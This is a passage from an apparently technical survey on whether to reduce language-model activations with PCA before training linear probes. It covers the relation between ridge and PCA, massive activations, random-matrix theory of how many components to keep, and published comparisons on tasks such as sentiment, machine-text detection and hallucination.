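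The $n-1$ components span that same space. Rotating the activations into these components preserves lengths, so the loss and the penalty are unchanged, and the fitted probe gives the same score to every text, including new ones. This holds for ridge regression and ridge logistic regression if the constant is unpenalised and the researcher fits PCA and the probe on the same training texts. If PCA with $k = n-1$ gives a different result from no PCA, the cause must be something else, such as a solver that stopped early or a change of scale.

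Standardising the components after PCA keeps the same $k$ directions but gives them equal variance. In ridge regression, the penalty then shrinks all their coefficients by the same factor, so it no longer affects the probe's direction. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) reports that this step can be harmful in image models. The score for predicting the effect of combined rotations and shifts of photographs fell from 0.79 to 0.38 for DINOv2 and from 0.75 to 0.29 for CLIP.

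### PCA and the ridge penalty

For linear regression, PCA and ridge differ in only one factor. Suppose the regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. Its predictions for the training texts are

$$\hat y = \bar y + \sum_j f_j\,(u_j^\top y)\,u_j, \qquad f_j = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ or } 0 & \text{for PCA}\\[2pt] \dfrac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda} & \text{for ridge}\end{cases}$$

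Here $y$ is the vector of labels, $\bar y$ is their average, and $u_j$ is column $j$ of $U$, which gives the texts' positions along component $j$, scaled to length 1. PCA followed by ordinary least squares either keeps a component's contribution in full or removes it. Ridge shrinks each contribution, by a larger fraction when the component's variance is smaller. With $\lambda = 100$, ridge keeps 99% of a component's contribution if $s_j^2 = 10{,}000$, 50% if $s_j^2 = 100$, and 1% if $s_j^2 = 1$.

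Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011), in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, derive the expected error that each method adds. For both methods, component $j$ contributes

$$f_j^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (1-f_j)^2\, v_j\beta_j^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels, $v_j = s_j^2/n$ is the variance along the component, and $\beta_j$ is its true weight. The first term is the cost of fitting noise, and the second is the cost of losing signal. The best $f_j$ depends on $\beta_j$, which neither method knows. Both use the component's variance as a stand-in.

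If PCA keeps exactly the components with $s_j^2 \ge \lambda$, its added error is at most four times that of ridge with the same $\lambda$. Ridge has $f_j \ge \tfrac12$ for every component that PCA keeps and $f_j < \tfrac12$ for every one it drops, so PCA in effect rounds each $f_j$ to 1 or 0. This rounding at most doubles the factor that multiplies each error, and so at most quadruples the factor's square.

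There is no such limit on how much worse ridge can do than PCA. Suppose one high-variance component carries all the signal and thousands of weaker ones carry only noise. A small $\lambda$ lets ridge fit the noise, and a large one shrinks the signal. PCA can keep only the signal component, without shrinking it. *Kernel ridge vs. principal component regression* (Dicker, Foster and Hsu, 2016) also finds that the two methods differ strikingly in how well they exploit favourable structure.

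The limit of four applies to new labels for the same texts and assumes a cutoff that matches $\lambda$, so these results don't show that PCA is safe in probing. The limit isn't guaranteed if a researcher always keeps 64 components.

### The usual reasons for using PCA

Researchers usually give four reasons for using PCA before a probe: fewer weights to fit, steadier results, less memory and faster sweeps over layers.

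With $k = 64$, a linear probe has 65 parameters instead of 8,193. This is an advantage over an unpenalised probe, but a ridge probe already has much less freedom than its number of weights suggests. Its effective degrees of freedom, the sum of the factors $f_j$, can't exceed $n-1$ and are often far fewer.

There is little evidence that PCA makes results steadier. Yao and colleagues used 64 components to distinguish rhetorical questions from sincere ones. PCA changed AUROC by less than one percentage point, but they tested this only for the difference of means, which has no iterative fitting that could be unstable. They also used 64 components for logistic regression because the 64th held well under 1% of the variance, but that doesn't show that the later components are negligible together. One of their datasets had 384 training texts and therefore up to 383 components. If each of the 319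 components after the 64th held 0.2% of the variance, together they would hold about 64%.

*A note on the variance in principal component regression* (van der Veen, 2023) shows that omitting an important principal component from a regression can raise the variance of the estimates above that of ordinary least squares, although omission usually lowers it.

Storing principal components instead of full activations saves memory. For 400 texts with $d = 8{,}192$, one layer's activations contain 3.3 million numbers, while 64 components per text come to 25,600, which is 128 times fewer. But the researcher must also store $W$, which has 524,288 entries, so the overall saving is about sixfold. This saving grows with the number of texts.

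PCA makes sweeps much faster, but a ridge probe can get most of this benefit without discarding any components. Keeping all 399 shrinks the problem by a factor of 20, and the researcher can reuse one decomposition per layer for every value of $\lambda$. After training, the researcher can convert the probe back to $d$ weights, so scoring a new text takes as much compute as with any other linear probe.

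PCA can speed up scoring when the detector compares each new text with stored examples. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) detect attacks on language models by finding the most similar activations among about 65,000 training examples. They give noise reduction and faster inference as reasons for PCA, and tune the number of components, with no PCA as one option.

### When the label lies in a low-variance direction

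In a dataset of four activations, (10, 1) and (−10, 1) have label 1, and (10, −1) and (−10, −1) have label 0. The second coordinate determines the label, and the first is unrelated to it. The first coordinate accounts for 99% of the variance, so PCA with $k = 1$ keeps only that coordinate. Both classes then consist of the values 10 and −10, so no probe of any kind can do better than chance.

Ridge regression keeps the information. The squared singular values are 400 and 4. With labels coded as 1 and −1 and $\lambda = 4$, the scores are 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other. Raising $\lambda$ to 400 shrinks them to about 0.01 and −0.01, but the AUROC is still 1. With noisy data, a penalty that large could seriously harm the classifier, because it would shrink a chance correlation with the first coordinate much less than the true signal.

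Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, warned against the growing belief that low-variance components are rarely useful. He used four examples, three from earlier publications, to show that low-variance components can matter as much as high-variance ones. The misconception may have come partly from two well-known textbook cases in which only the leading components seemed to matter. A later analysis of one case found that the seventh, eighth and twelfth of its 13 components also mattered.

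There is still some reason to expect the leading components to be useful. A component with variance $v_j$ and true weight $\beta_j$ contributes $v_j\beta_j^2$ to the variation in the label, so if the weights are similar in size, high-variance components contribute most. But the weights may not be similar, and Cook's *Fisher Lecture* (2007) describes the role of PCA in regression as less clear-cut than its role in summarising the predictors. *On the explanatory power of principal components* (2014) presents its result as a partial answer to why PCA works in regression as often as it does.

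Whether the leading components capture the property being probed depends largely on what else varies among the texts. In Marks and Tegmark's plots, true and false statements separate clearly along the leading components, plausibly because the statements follow templates in which little varies except a few names and whether the statement is true. Ordinary conversations also vary in topic, length and style, so a subtle property could appear mainly in much lower-ranked components.

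### Coordinates with huge values

Variance is an especially poor guide in transformers because a few coordinates take enormous values at a few tokens, as Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In one example from LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median magnitude was 0.2. The huge values in that model occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the appearance of these values to a single coordinate of the input to one feed-forward layer.

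The model depends on these values, but they carry little information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages instead didn't change accuracy.

PCA is sensitive to these huge coordinates because it measures variance in absolute units. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, which is small relative to the average but far larger than the standard deviation of about 0.5 for ordinary coordinates. Centring removes the average and leaves the variation. If a researcher takes activations at the full stop after a one-sentence statement, and the two huge coordinates there have standard deviations of 141 and 83, those two would hold about 96% of the variance across all 4,096 coordinates.

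Mean pooling could also make the leading component mostly reflect text length. A value of 2,600 at the first token adds 52 to the average of a 50-token text but only 26 to that of a 100-token text.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in the middle layers of ten models. The first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance across tokens. Leaving out the first token of each text solved the problem in some models but not in others:

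| Model | First component's share, all tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

A common rule is to keep enough components to hold 95% of the variance. Applied to all tokens in any of these models, this rule would keep only the first component. Delisle and Tan also trained probes on four text-classification tasks in eight models, and the first component was almost useless for these tasks despite holding nearly all the variance. Probes using it alone averaged 38% to 40% accuracy, only slightly above the roughly 35% expected from guessing. Probes using the full activations averaged 79% to 86%, and removing the first component changed those averages by less than 0.2 percentage points.

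Separately from massive activations, some coordinates are large at most tokens. Sun and colleagues identified 10 of these in LLaMA2-7B, none of which had massive activations. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, use the term "rogue dimensions" for coordinates that are far from zero on average and vary a lot. They found that between one and five of them dominated cosine similarity in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In XLNet's final layer, the similarities computed after removing one coordinate explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones. These coordinates influenced the models' predictions much less than they influenced the similarities. Similarly, *DINOv3* (2025) reports that removing outlier coordinates from its image model after training hardly affected performance.

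Standardising each coordinate before PCA limits the problem. Every coordinate then has a variance of 1, so two that were huge account for only 2/4,096 of the total. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardised activations also gave word similarities closer to human judgments. But standardisation amplifies coordinates that hardly vary, including any that contain only noise. *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* (2009) describes the dependence of principal components on scale as one of two general concerns about them. "The first 64 components" is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher also reports how they scaled the coordinates.

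A simple check is to compare the first component with the length of the activation vectors. Delisle and Tan found a correlation above 0.999 between the two in Pythia-1.4B. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) makes the same comparison and repeats PCA after scaling every activation to length 1.

Some researchers go further and discard the leading components. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) took older word vectors that don't depend on context, subtracted the average vector, and removed roughly the top $d/100$ components, which largely reflected how common a word was. This improved agreement with human judgments of word similarity by an average of 2.3%, as well as 34 of 40 results with neural text classifiers.

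The case for discarding dominant components before training a linear probe is weaker. Cosine similarity has no adjustable weights, so a dominant direction always affects it, but a probe can learn to ignore that direction. The negligible change in Delisle and Tan's probes fits this explanation. At $d = 4{,}096$, the rule would discard about 41 components. If a researcher computed the components from activations on Marks and Tegmark's statements, the discarded ones could include those that separate true statements from false ones.

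### Which texts to use for PCA

A researcher can compute the components from the labelled texts or from a large unlabelled corpus. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) tries both on Pythia models, with the sentiment of film reviews as the label.

Components computed from the labelled texts reflect what varies in the task at hand, but $n$ texts give at most $n-1$ components, and a small sample estimates them poorly. In the example with $d = 4{,}096$ coordinates, the class difference adds 2.25 to the variance along the informative direction. By a standard result in random matrix theory, the leading component aligns with such a direction only if the added variance exceeds $\sqrt{d/n}$, in units of the noise variance. With 400 texts the threshold is 3.2, so PCA would miss the informative direction. With 100,000 unlabelled texts of the same kind, the first component would lie within about 10 degrees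 of that direction. Real activations don't spread their noise evenly over all directions, so a small sample may do better than this example suggests.

The leading principal components of activations from a general corpus may describe token position, punctuation or subject matter. If a property rarely varies in ordinary text, the components that capture it may rank too low to be kept.

Principal components computed from labelled texts may also be specific to one dataset. Yao and colleagues computed them separately for questions from Twitter and Reddit, and corresponding components had an average cosine similarity near zero. This average overstates the mismatch if both sets contain the same directions in a different order or with opposite signs. As with standardisation, researchers should fit PCA on the training texts only.

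### Alternatives to PCA

Random projection multiplies each activation by a random $k \times d$ matrix. Constructing the matrix requires no data, and with enough dimensions the projection approximately preserves the distances between activations. Unlike PCA, it doesn't systematically discard low-variance directions, but it also doesn't remove noise. In the four-point example with the label in the low-variance coordinate, a random direction separates the classes about 6% of the time.

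Partial least squares chooses directions by their covariance with the label. With two classes, its first direction is the difference of class means, so in that same example it finds the informative coordinate first. Because it uses the labels, it can also fit noise, so class separation in a few of its dimensions is much weaker evidence of a real difference than separation in a few principal components.

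A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary that usually contains many more than $d$ of them. A researcher can then train a probe on the features most closely related to the label. Delisle and Tan averaged the features over the tokens of each text. Average probe accuracy ranged from 74% to 81% across models with 20 features, and from 78% to 84% with 100. Probes trained on the full activations were more accurate in every model. Features can miss much of the variation in activations even when reconstruction scores are high. Autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left a third of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

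## How many components to keep, in theory

Keeping too few principal components can discard the property a probe is meant to detect, and keeping too many lets the probe fit noise. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues work out this trade-off exactly for a simplified version of probing. The best number of components, $k$, depends on the number of labels, the number of unlabelled texts available for PCA, the noise in the labels, and how closely the label follows high-variance directions. It can be as small as 1 or as large as $d$.

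### One strong direction

In their model, activations are normally distributed with variance $\lambda > 1$ along one direction $v$ and variance 1 along every direction perpendicular to it. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes each such activation as a signal, which is a random multiple of $v$, plus noise that is equally strong in all directions.

The researcher computes $k$ principal components from $n_u$ unlabelled activations. After projecting $n$ other activations, which have labels, onto these components, the researcher fits a linear regression without a penalty. The labels follow $y = w^\top x + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. If $k$ exceeds $n$, many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly, and the regression takes the shortest one. (The paper writes $p$, $n_l$ and $m$ for $d$, $n$ and $k$.)

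The formulas hold in the limit where all these numbers are large and their ratios are fixed. They agreed closely with simulations at $d = 500$.

### Three parts of the error

The expected squared distance between the fitted weights and the true ones is

$$\lVert w\rVert^2\,(\text{missing} + \text{leaked}) \;+\; \frac{\min(k/n,\,1)}{|k/n-1|}\,\big(\sigma^2+\tau^2\big).$$

The missing signal is the share of $w$ that the regression can't recover. When $k$ is below $n$, this is the share in the discarded components. When $k$ is above $n$, part of the signal in the kept components is missing too, because $n$ labels can determine the weights along only $n$ directions.

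Leaked signal comes from discarded directions that are correlated with kept ones. Suppose $\lambda = 3$, the label is the activation's coordinate along $v$, and the only component kept, $u$, is at 45 degrees to $v$. The true weight along $u$ is 0.71. But activations with a high coordinate along $u$ also tend to have a high coordinate along the discarded part of $v$, so the regression weight on $u$ includes both effects and rises to 1.06. With many labels, this weight has a squared error of 0.75 on new texts, compared with 1 for the true weight. In the settings that Njaradi and colleagues examined, the leak was small compared with the other parts.

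The last term is the variance. It includes the label noise $\sigma^2$ and also $\tau^2$, the part of the discarded signal that does not leak and acts as extra noise. A probe can therefore have a large variance even if every label is correct.

The error in predicting new labels includes an additional $\sigma^2$, which no probe can remove. It also weights errors along $v$ by $\lambda$ instead of 1, because activations vary more in that direction.

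### As many components as labels

The fraction in front of the variance can be extremely large. The table applies the formulas to $n = 200$ labels and $d = 4{,}096$, assuming unlimited unlabelled texts, $\lambda = 3$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$. The true weight vector has length 1, and 75% of its squared length lies along $v$. The last column shows the correlation between the probe's scores and the labels before noise is added. This correlation matters more than squared error for a probe used as a classifier, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

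| Components kept, $k$ | Variance factor | Error from missing signal | Error from variance | Total error, including noise of 1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.24 | 2.49 | 0.76 |
| 190 | 19 | 0.24 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.16 | 0.30 | 2.45 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 2.01 | 0.05 | 3.07 | 0.45 |

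Predicting the average label for every text would give an error of 3.5. With 190 components, the probe is seven times worse than that.

When $k = n$, exactly one weight vector fits all the labels, noise included. The labelled texts hardly vary along some combination of the kept components, so fitting the noise requires enormous weights on that combination. When $k$ is much larger than $n$, many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly, and the shortest one avoids enormous weights. The error therefore rises to a peak and then falls, a pattern called double descent. In this example it falls to 2.37 at around 700 components, then rises again because the fitted weights shrink towards zero and miss most of the signal.

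Without a penalty, keeping about as many components as there are labels is therefore the worst choice. A researcher can't detect this from training error, which is proportional to $1 - k/n$ when $k$ is below $n$ and reaches zero exactly at $k = n$. Someone who picks the smallest $k$ that fits the training labels perfectly will choose the value where test error peaks.

This warning applies to components computed from other texts. Components computed from the labelled texts behave differently because the labelled texts always vary along them. Keeping all 199 components from the labelled texts is equivalent to using no PCA and gives a variance factor of 0.05 in this example, compared with 199 for the same number of components from other texts.

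Green and Romanov (2024), in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*, find that when PCA is fitted to the labelled texts, the variance still rises with every component kept, but becomes infinite only when $n$ is about equal to $d$ and the researcher keeps every component. Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024), in *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, also find that PCA prevents the peak, and Huang, Hogg and Villar show that it can for some kinds of data. Random projections, which don't depend on the labelled texts, don't prevent the peak. Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, gives an example of double descent with $n = 200$ and $d = 400$.

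Components computed from the labelled texts avoid the peak, but they can still give higher error than components from unlabelled texts. Njaradi and colleagues compared the two sources in the model with $d = 500$ and $\lambda = 5$. When the label depended only on $v$, components from unlabelled texts gave lower error whenever there were more unlabelled texts than labelled ones. When only half of the squared length of $w$ lay along $v$, they gave lower error only if there were far more unlabelled texts than labelled ones.

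### When PCA misses a real direction

The table assumed enough unlabelled texts for PCA to find $v$ exactly. With fewer texts, the first component $u_1$ is at an angle to $v$. With $\gamma = d/n_u$, the squared cosine of that angle, or squared overlap, approaches

$$(u_1^\top v)^2 \;\to\; \frac{1-\gamma/(\lambda-1)^2}{1+\gamma/(\lambda-1)} \quad\text{if } \gamma < (\lambda-1)^2,$$

and zero otherwise. Researchers call this threshold the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, whose work *Sparse PCA* (2024) lists among the key papers behind the result.

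The threshold exists because some directions in a small sample have high variance by chance. Suppose $n_u = 1{,}024$ and $d = 4{,}096$, so $\gamma = 4$. Even if every direction had a true variance of 1, the sample variance along some direction would be about $(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2 = 9$, so a direction with a true variance of 3 doesn't stand out.

The formula gives these values for $\lambda = 3$ and $d = 4{,}096$. The last column assumes that the label depends only on $v$ and that the researcher has many labels but keeps only the first component. The unexplained share then simplifies to $\gamma/(\lambda-1)^2$.

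| Unlabelled texts, $n_u$ | $\gamma$ | Squared overlap of $u_1$ with $v$ | Share of the signal's variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2,048 | 2 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1,024 or fewer | 4 or more | 0 | 100% |

*Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) gives the threshold as a critical number of samples, $d/(\lambda-1)^2$ in this notation. It grows quickly as the direction gets weaker. At $d = 4{,}096$, PCA needs more than 1,024 texts to detect a variance of 3, more than 16,384 for a variance of 1.5, and more than 409,600 for 1.1. With finite samples the threshold is not sharp, and *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) explains that the probability of losing the direction increases gradually.

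Below the threshold, many components together still contain information about the true direction $v$, even though the first component alone does not. The lecture notes' conclusion that there is "absolutely no hope whatsoever" of learning about $v$ from PCA is true only of the first component. Green and Romanov show that large groups of components contain more of $v$ than random directions would, even when each component is almost perpendicular to it. With only 455 unlabelled texts in the example ($\gamma = 9$), all 455 components together contain $\lambda/(\gamma-1+\lambda) = 27\%$ of the squared length of $v$, while 455 random directions would contain 11%. Green and Romanov warn against automatically discarding components that look like noise, as researchers do when they plot the variances and cut where the curve flattens.

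### Three regimes for the best $k$

When the label depends only on $v$, the best number of components for predicting new labels follows this pattern:

| Unlabelled texts | Labels | Best $k$ | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Close to $d$ | PCA can't find the strong direction, so discarding components loses signal |
| Many | Few | Small | PCA finds the strong direction, and the other components mostly add variance |
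| Any number | Many | Close to $d$ | The labels are sufficient to estimate every weight |

Njaradi and colleagues argue that the middle row is the most typical of modern machine learning. That row also describes much of probing, because running a transformer on more unlabelled text takes little work compared with labelling it. They find that, under a broad range of conditions, adding an unlabelled text reduces the error more than adding a labelled one.

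With fewer labels than dimensions, the error can have a minimum on each side of the peak, one at a small $k$ and the other at a large $k$. A slight change in the amount of data can then make the best $k$ jump from one to the other.

When there are more labels than dimensions, the change is usually gradual. With unlimited unlabelled texts, discarding the last few components increases the error only if

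$$n > d\left(1+\frac{1}{S\,(1-r^2)}\right), \qquad S = \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $S$ is the signal-to-noise ratio and $r^2$ is the share of the squared length of $w$ that lies along $v$. At $d = 4{,}096$, with $S = 9$ and $r^2 = 0.75$, a researcher needs about 5,900 labels before keeping all the components is worthwhile. If noisier labels reduce $S$ to 1, the number rises to about 20,500. With $S$ back at 9 and $r^2 = 0$, it falls to about 4,600. If $r^2 = 1$, discarding the other components always helps, because they contain only noise.

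A small $k$ therefore works better when the labels are noisy or when they follow the high-variance direction. A small $k$ also works better when $\lambda$ is larger, because PCA can find a stronger direction with fewer texts.

Green and Romanov derive a rule for the opposite case, in which the true weights have no preferred direction and the components come from the labelled texts. The rule is to keep each component whose sample variance exceeds $d/(nS)$. More labels lower this cutoff and more noise raises it. The rule is hard to apply because $S$ is unknown, but it shows why a fixed number of components, such as 64, can't be right for every dataset.

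A ridge penalty weakens the case for discarding components. When Njaradi and colleagues added one to their model, a stronger penalty narrowed the range of conditions in which a small $k$ was best, partly because ridge removes the error peak on its own. Green and Romanov found that ridge with the best penalty always beats PCA with the best $k$ when all directions have equal variance, but that PCA did better when the label followed a single direction with large enough variance. The choice between ridge and PCA therefore depends on the same alignment that determines the best $k$.

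### Sentiment probes on Pythia

Njaradi and colleagues tested these predictions on Pythia, a family of open language models. They used ten publicly available checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of a model with 70 million parameters and $d = 512$. The task, SST-2, was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

They took activations from the final layer at the last token of each sentence. They computed the components from up to 102,400 passages of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. For each of ten training-set sizes between 100 and 67,349 sentences, they trained linear probes with 14 values of $k$ between 2 and 512 and recorded which $k$ gave the highest accuracy on 872 other sentences.

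With 2,000 labels, the best $k$ was well below 512, and it was smaller for later checkpoints. With the largest training sets, accuracy rose steadily with $k$. Both results match the theory.

The results with about 100 labels look like an exception, because a small $k$ should be best with few labels and plenty of unlabelled text, but the best $k$ was high again. Njaradi and colleagues suggest that sentiment is only weakly aligned with the leading components. Under their formulas, this could make a high $k$ best. For example, with unlimited unlabelled texts, $n = 100$, $d = 512$, and none of the label along the strong direction, keeping all the components beats keeping a few whenever $S$ is above about 1.2. Noise may also explain part of the exception, because the best $k$ varied more between runs when the training set was small, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 872 sentences has a standard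 error of 1.4 percentage points.

The experiment is a weaker test of the theory's predictions about unlabelled data. Njaradi and colleagues treat the checkpoint's age as a stand-in for the number of unlabelled texts, but they ran PCA on the same number of passages for most checkpoints, so the checkpoints differed mainly in the language model itself. With $d = 512$ and 102,400 passages, $\gamma$ is 0.005, so a direction with only 7% more variance than the others would be above the detection threshold.

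They also report that PCA with a tuned $k$ consistently did as well as or better than using all 512 dimensions. This was almost guaranteed, because $k = 512$ was one of the options and they chose $k$ using the same validation accuracy they reported. A fair comparison would need a separate test set.

### Nine tasks and corrupted labels

Njaradi and colleagues repeated the experiment on the nine tasks of GLUE, a language understanding benchmark that includes SST-2, and added a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. To test the effect of noise, they replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the training labels with random ones and left the validation labels unchanged. In a task with two classes, about half the random labels are correct by chance, so replacing 80% of the labels makes about 40% of them wrong.

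This table shows the average best $k$ for six of the tasks in the smaller model, with components from the Pile.

| Task | Original labels | 50% replaced | 80% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 432 | 368 | 306 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 327 | 245 | 154 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 276 | 200 | 117 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 128 | 108 | 113 |
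| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 12 | 24 | 37 |

Averaged over all nine tasks, the best $k$ fell by 40% between the original labels and the noisiest ones, and by 51% in the larger model. With components from the task's own texts, the reductions were 47% and 54%. The decrease agrees with the theory, but it isn't uniform. For CoLA and RTE, the best $k$ was higher with 80% of labels replaced than with 50%.

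It rose throughout for WNLI. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to instability, since WNLI has only 634 training examples. Its validation set also repeats sentences from the training set with the opposite label, so a probe that learns the training sentences well can do worse in validation.

Differences between tasks affect the best $k$ at least as much as noise does. CoLA has more training examples than STS-B, yet its average best $k$ was 14, compared with 276 for STS-B. A researcher therefore can't choose a good $k$ from $n$ and $d$ alone. These numbers are averages over checkpoints, training-set sizes and random seeds, so they don't give the best $k$ for any particular number of labels.

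### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that activations are normally distributed is probably the least important one. Green and Romanov's formulas apply to any linear mixture of independent variables whose extreme values are sufficiently rare. Their simulations with nonlinear features also agreed closely with a linear approximation. Massive activations, which can dominate the leading components, are a more serious problem.

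The assumption of one strong direction matters more. In Pythia, the variances decline gradually, roughly as a power law. Njaradi and colleagues simulated a power law with $d = 200$ and found a similar pattern, except that with many unlabelled texts, the best $k$ was small when there were few labels and intermediate when there were more. Even in simulations of PCA followed by regression, the best $k$ differed from the predicted one by 16 components on average, or 8% of $d$.

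With a single strong direction, $v$ is also the first component whenever PCA can find it. In real activations, many other features can vary more than the intended property, so $k$ must be large enough to include components that come after those features. Green and Romanov studied 400 examples of data generated by 20 hidden factors. When the number of dimensions was large enough, the best $k$ was 20. The theory therefore supports keeping roughly as many components as there are strong directions, rather than one as a general rule. Researchers rarely know the number of strong directions in advance.

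Most probes use logistic regression instead of squared error, and this moves the peak. *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020) shows that the peak for squared error is where the number of features equals the number of examples, while for logistic regression it is where the classes become linearly separable. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, also find double descent in the classification error of logistic regression, and trace it to the ratio of features to examples above which the regression has no finite solution.

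Candès and Sur's threshold puts the start of separability at about $n/2$ components or fewer, so a researcher who trains an unpenalised logistic probe and avoids only $k \approx n$ could still choose a $k$ at the peak.

Finally, the theory assumes that new texts come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The unlabelled texts can have a different strong direction, and the closer the two directions are, the wider the range of conditions under which a small $k$ is best. But if the distribution changes between training and testing, the leaked signal can increase the error instead of reducing it. In the example with a component at 45 degrees to $v$, the leak reduced the error from 1 to 0.75. If the new texts vary no more along $v$ than along any other direction, the kept and discarded parts are no longer correlated, and the same leak increases the error from 0.5 to 0.625.

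## Measured effects of reducing dimension

In published comparisons on real activations, the number of principal components $k$ usually matters little once it reaches a few dozen, although in theory the best $k$ can be anywhere from 1 to $d$. A penalised linear probe on the full activations usually does about as well as one on the leading components, and sometimes slightly better.

### One hundred components or all 4,096

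Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, trained probes on Llama-3-8B ($d = 4{,}096$) to distinguish machine-written from human-written text. They used 16 datasets, each with $n = 1{,}500$ training texts and 500 test texts, and kept 100 components per layer. In one design, they trained a ridge logistic probe on each layer and averaged the scores. In the other, they concatenated the components from all layers and trained a single probe.

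They describe the results with and without PCA as nearly identical. For the averaged design, this is true of 12 of the 16 datasets, where AUROC changed by at most 0.006. The other four come from the hardest benchmark, which covers writing tasks such as summarising or restyling Wikipedia text. This table shows their average AUROC.

| Components per layer | Probes averaged over layers | One probe on all layers |
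|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.860 | 0.911 |
| 50 | 0.933 | 0.931 |
| 100 | 0.947 | 0.938 |
| 250 | 0.951 | 0.941 |
| No PCA | 0.959 | 0.959 |

Skipping PCA instead of reducing to 100 components lowered the share of text pairs ranked in the wrong order from 5.3% to 4.2% in the averaged design and from 6.2% to 4.1% in the joined design. With 500 test texts, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.01, so the difference on any one dataset could be noise. But skipping PCA gave the highest score for both designs on all four datasets.

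Skipping PCA is equivalent to keeping all 1,499 components at the same scale, so the last row gives the curve's final point. AUROC hardly changes between 100 and 250 components, then rises again, so a researcher who stopped at 250 would have wrongly concluded that the remaining components were useless.

In Yao and colleagues' study of rhetorical questions, keeping 64 components changed AUROC by less than one percentage point. The study used 3,200 training texts from Twitter and 384 from Reddit, and its main models were Qwen3-32B ($d = 5{,}120$) and Llama-3.3-70B ($d = 8{,}192$). The result applies only to the difference of class means, which is probably the linear probe least likely to show an effect.

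The difference-of-means probe multiplies the difference between the class means along each component by the text's position along that component, then adds up the results. Both factors are small when the component has little variance, so the components that PCA discards usually contribute little to the score. Logistic regression can give the same components large weights and use them to separate the classes. In the worked example with four statements about cities, keeping only one component left the difference-of-means probe's AUROC at 0.75 but lowered logistic regression's from 1 to 0.75.

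### When five points is a lot

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B ($d = 2{,}048$) to predict, before the model wrote its first word, how it would respond to a factual question. One probe predicted whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, and others predicted whether the answer would be correct. Each target had between 153 and 784 questions.

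Kazei used 16 components in the main experiments and tried values from 4 to 64 in an appendix. For each target, accuracy at the best layer stayed within a range of 5 percentage points across these values. Kazei concludes that the choice of 16 was not responsible for any of the reported numbers.

A change of five points is similar in size to the effects that Kazei wanted to measure, though small compared with an accuracy of 80% or 90%. Kazei measures what the activations add to the wording of the question by subtracting the accuracy of the best classifier that sees only features of the question from the accuracy of the classifier trained on activations. This margin is 7.4 points for distinguishing refusals from wrong answers, but only 2.4 points for correctness over all questions. A change of up to 5 points could triple the smaller margin or reverse its sign. The sweep also reselects the best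 of 29 layers for each $k$, which can hide larger changes at a single layer, and it doesn't test classifiers without PCA.

### A probe moved from one model to another

The best $k$ for a probe's own model may not be the best for reusing the probe elsewhere. In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Their probe is a small recurrent network, not a linear probe. It reads an answer's tokens in order and estimates the probability that each word is hallucinated, meaning that the image contradicts or doesn't support it. They trained it on about 13,300 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B ($d = 4{,}096$), labeled word by word.

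To use the probe on another model, they ran that model's answers through LLaVA and fitted a ridge regression that predicts LLaVA's $k$ component values for a word from the other model's activations. This step needs no labels. The LLaVA probe then takes the predicted values as input.

The table shows F1 scores in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged words that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated words that the probe flags).

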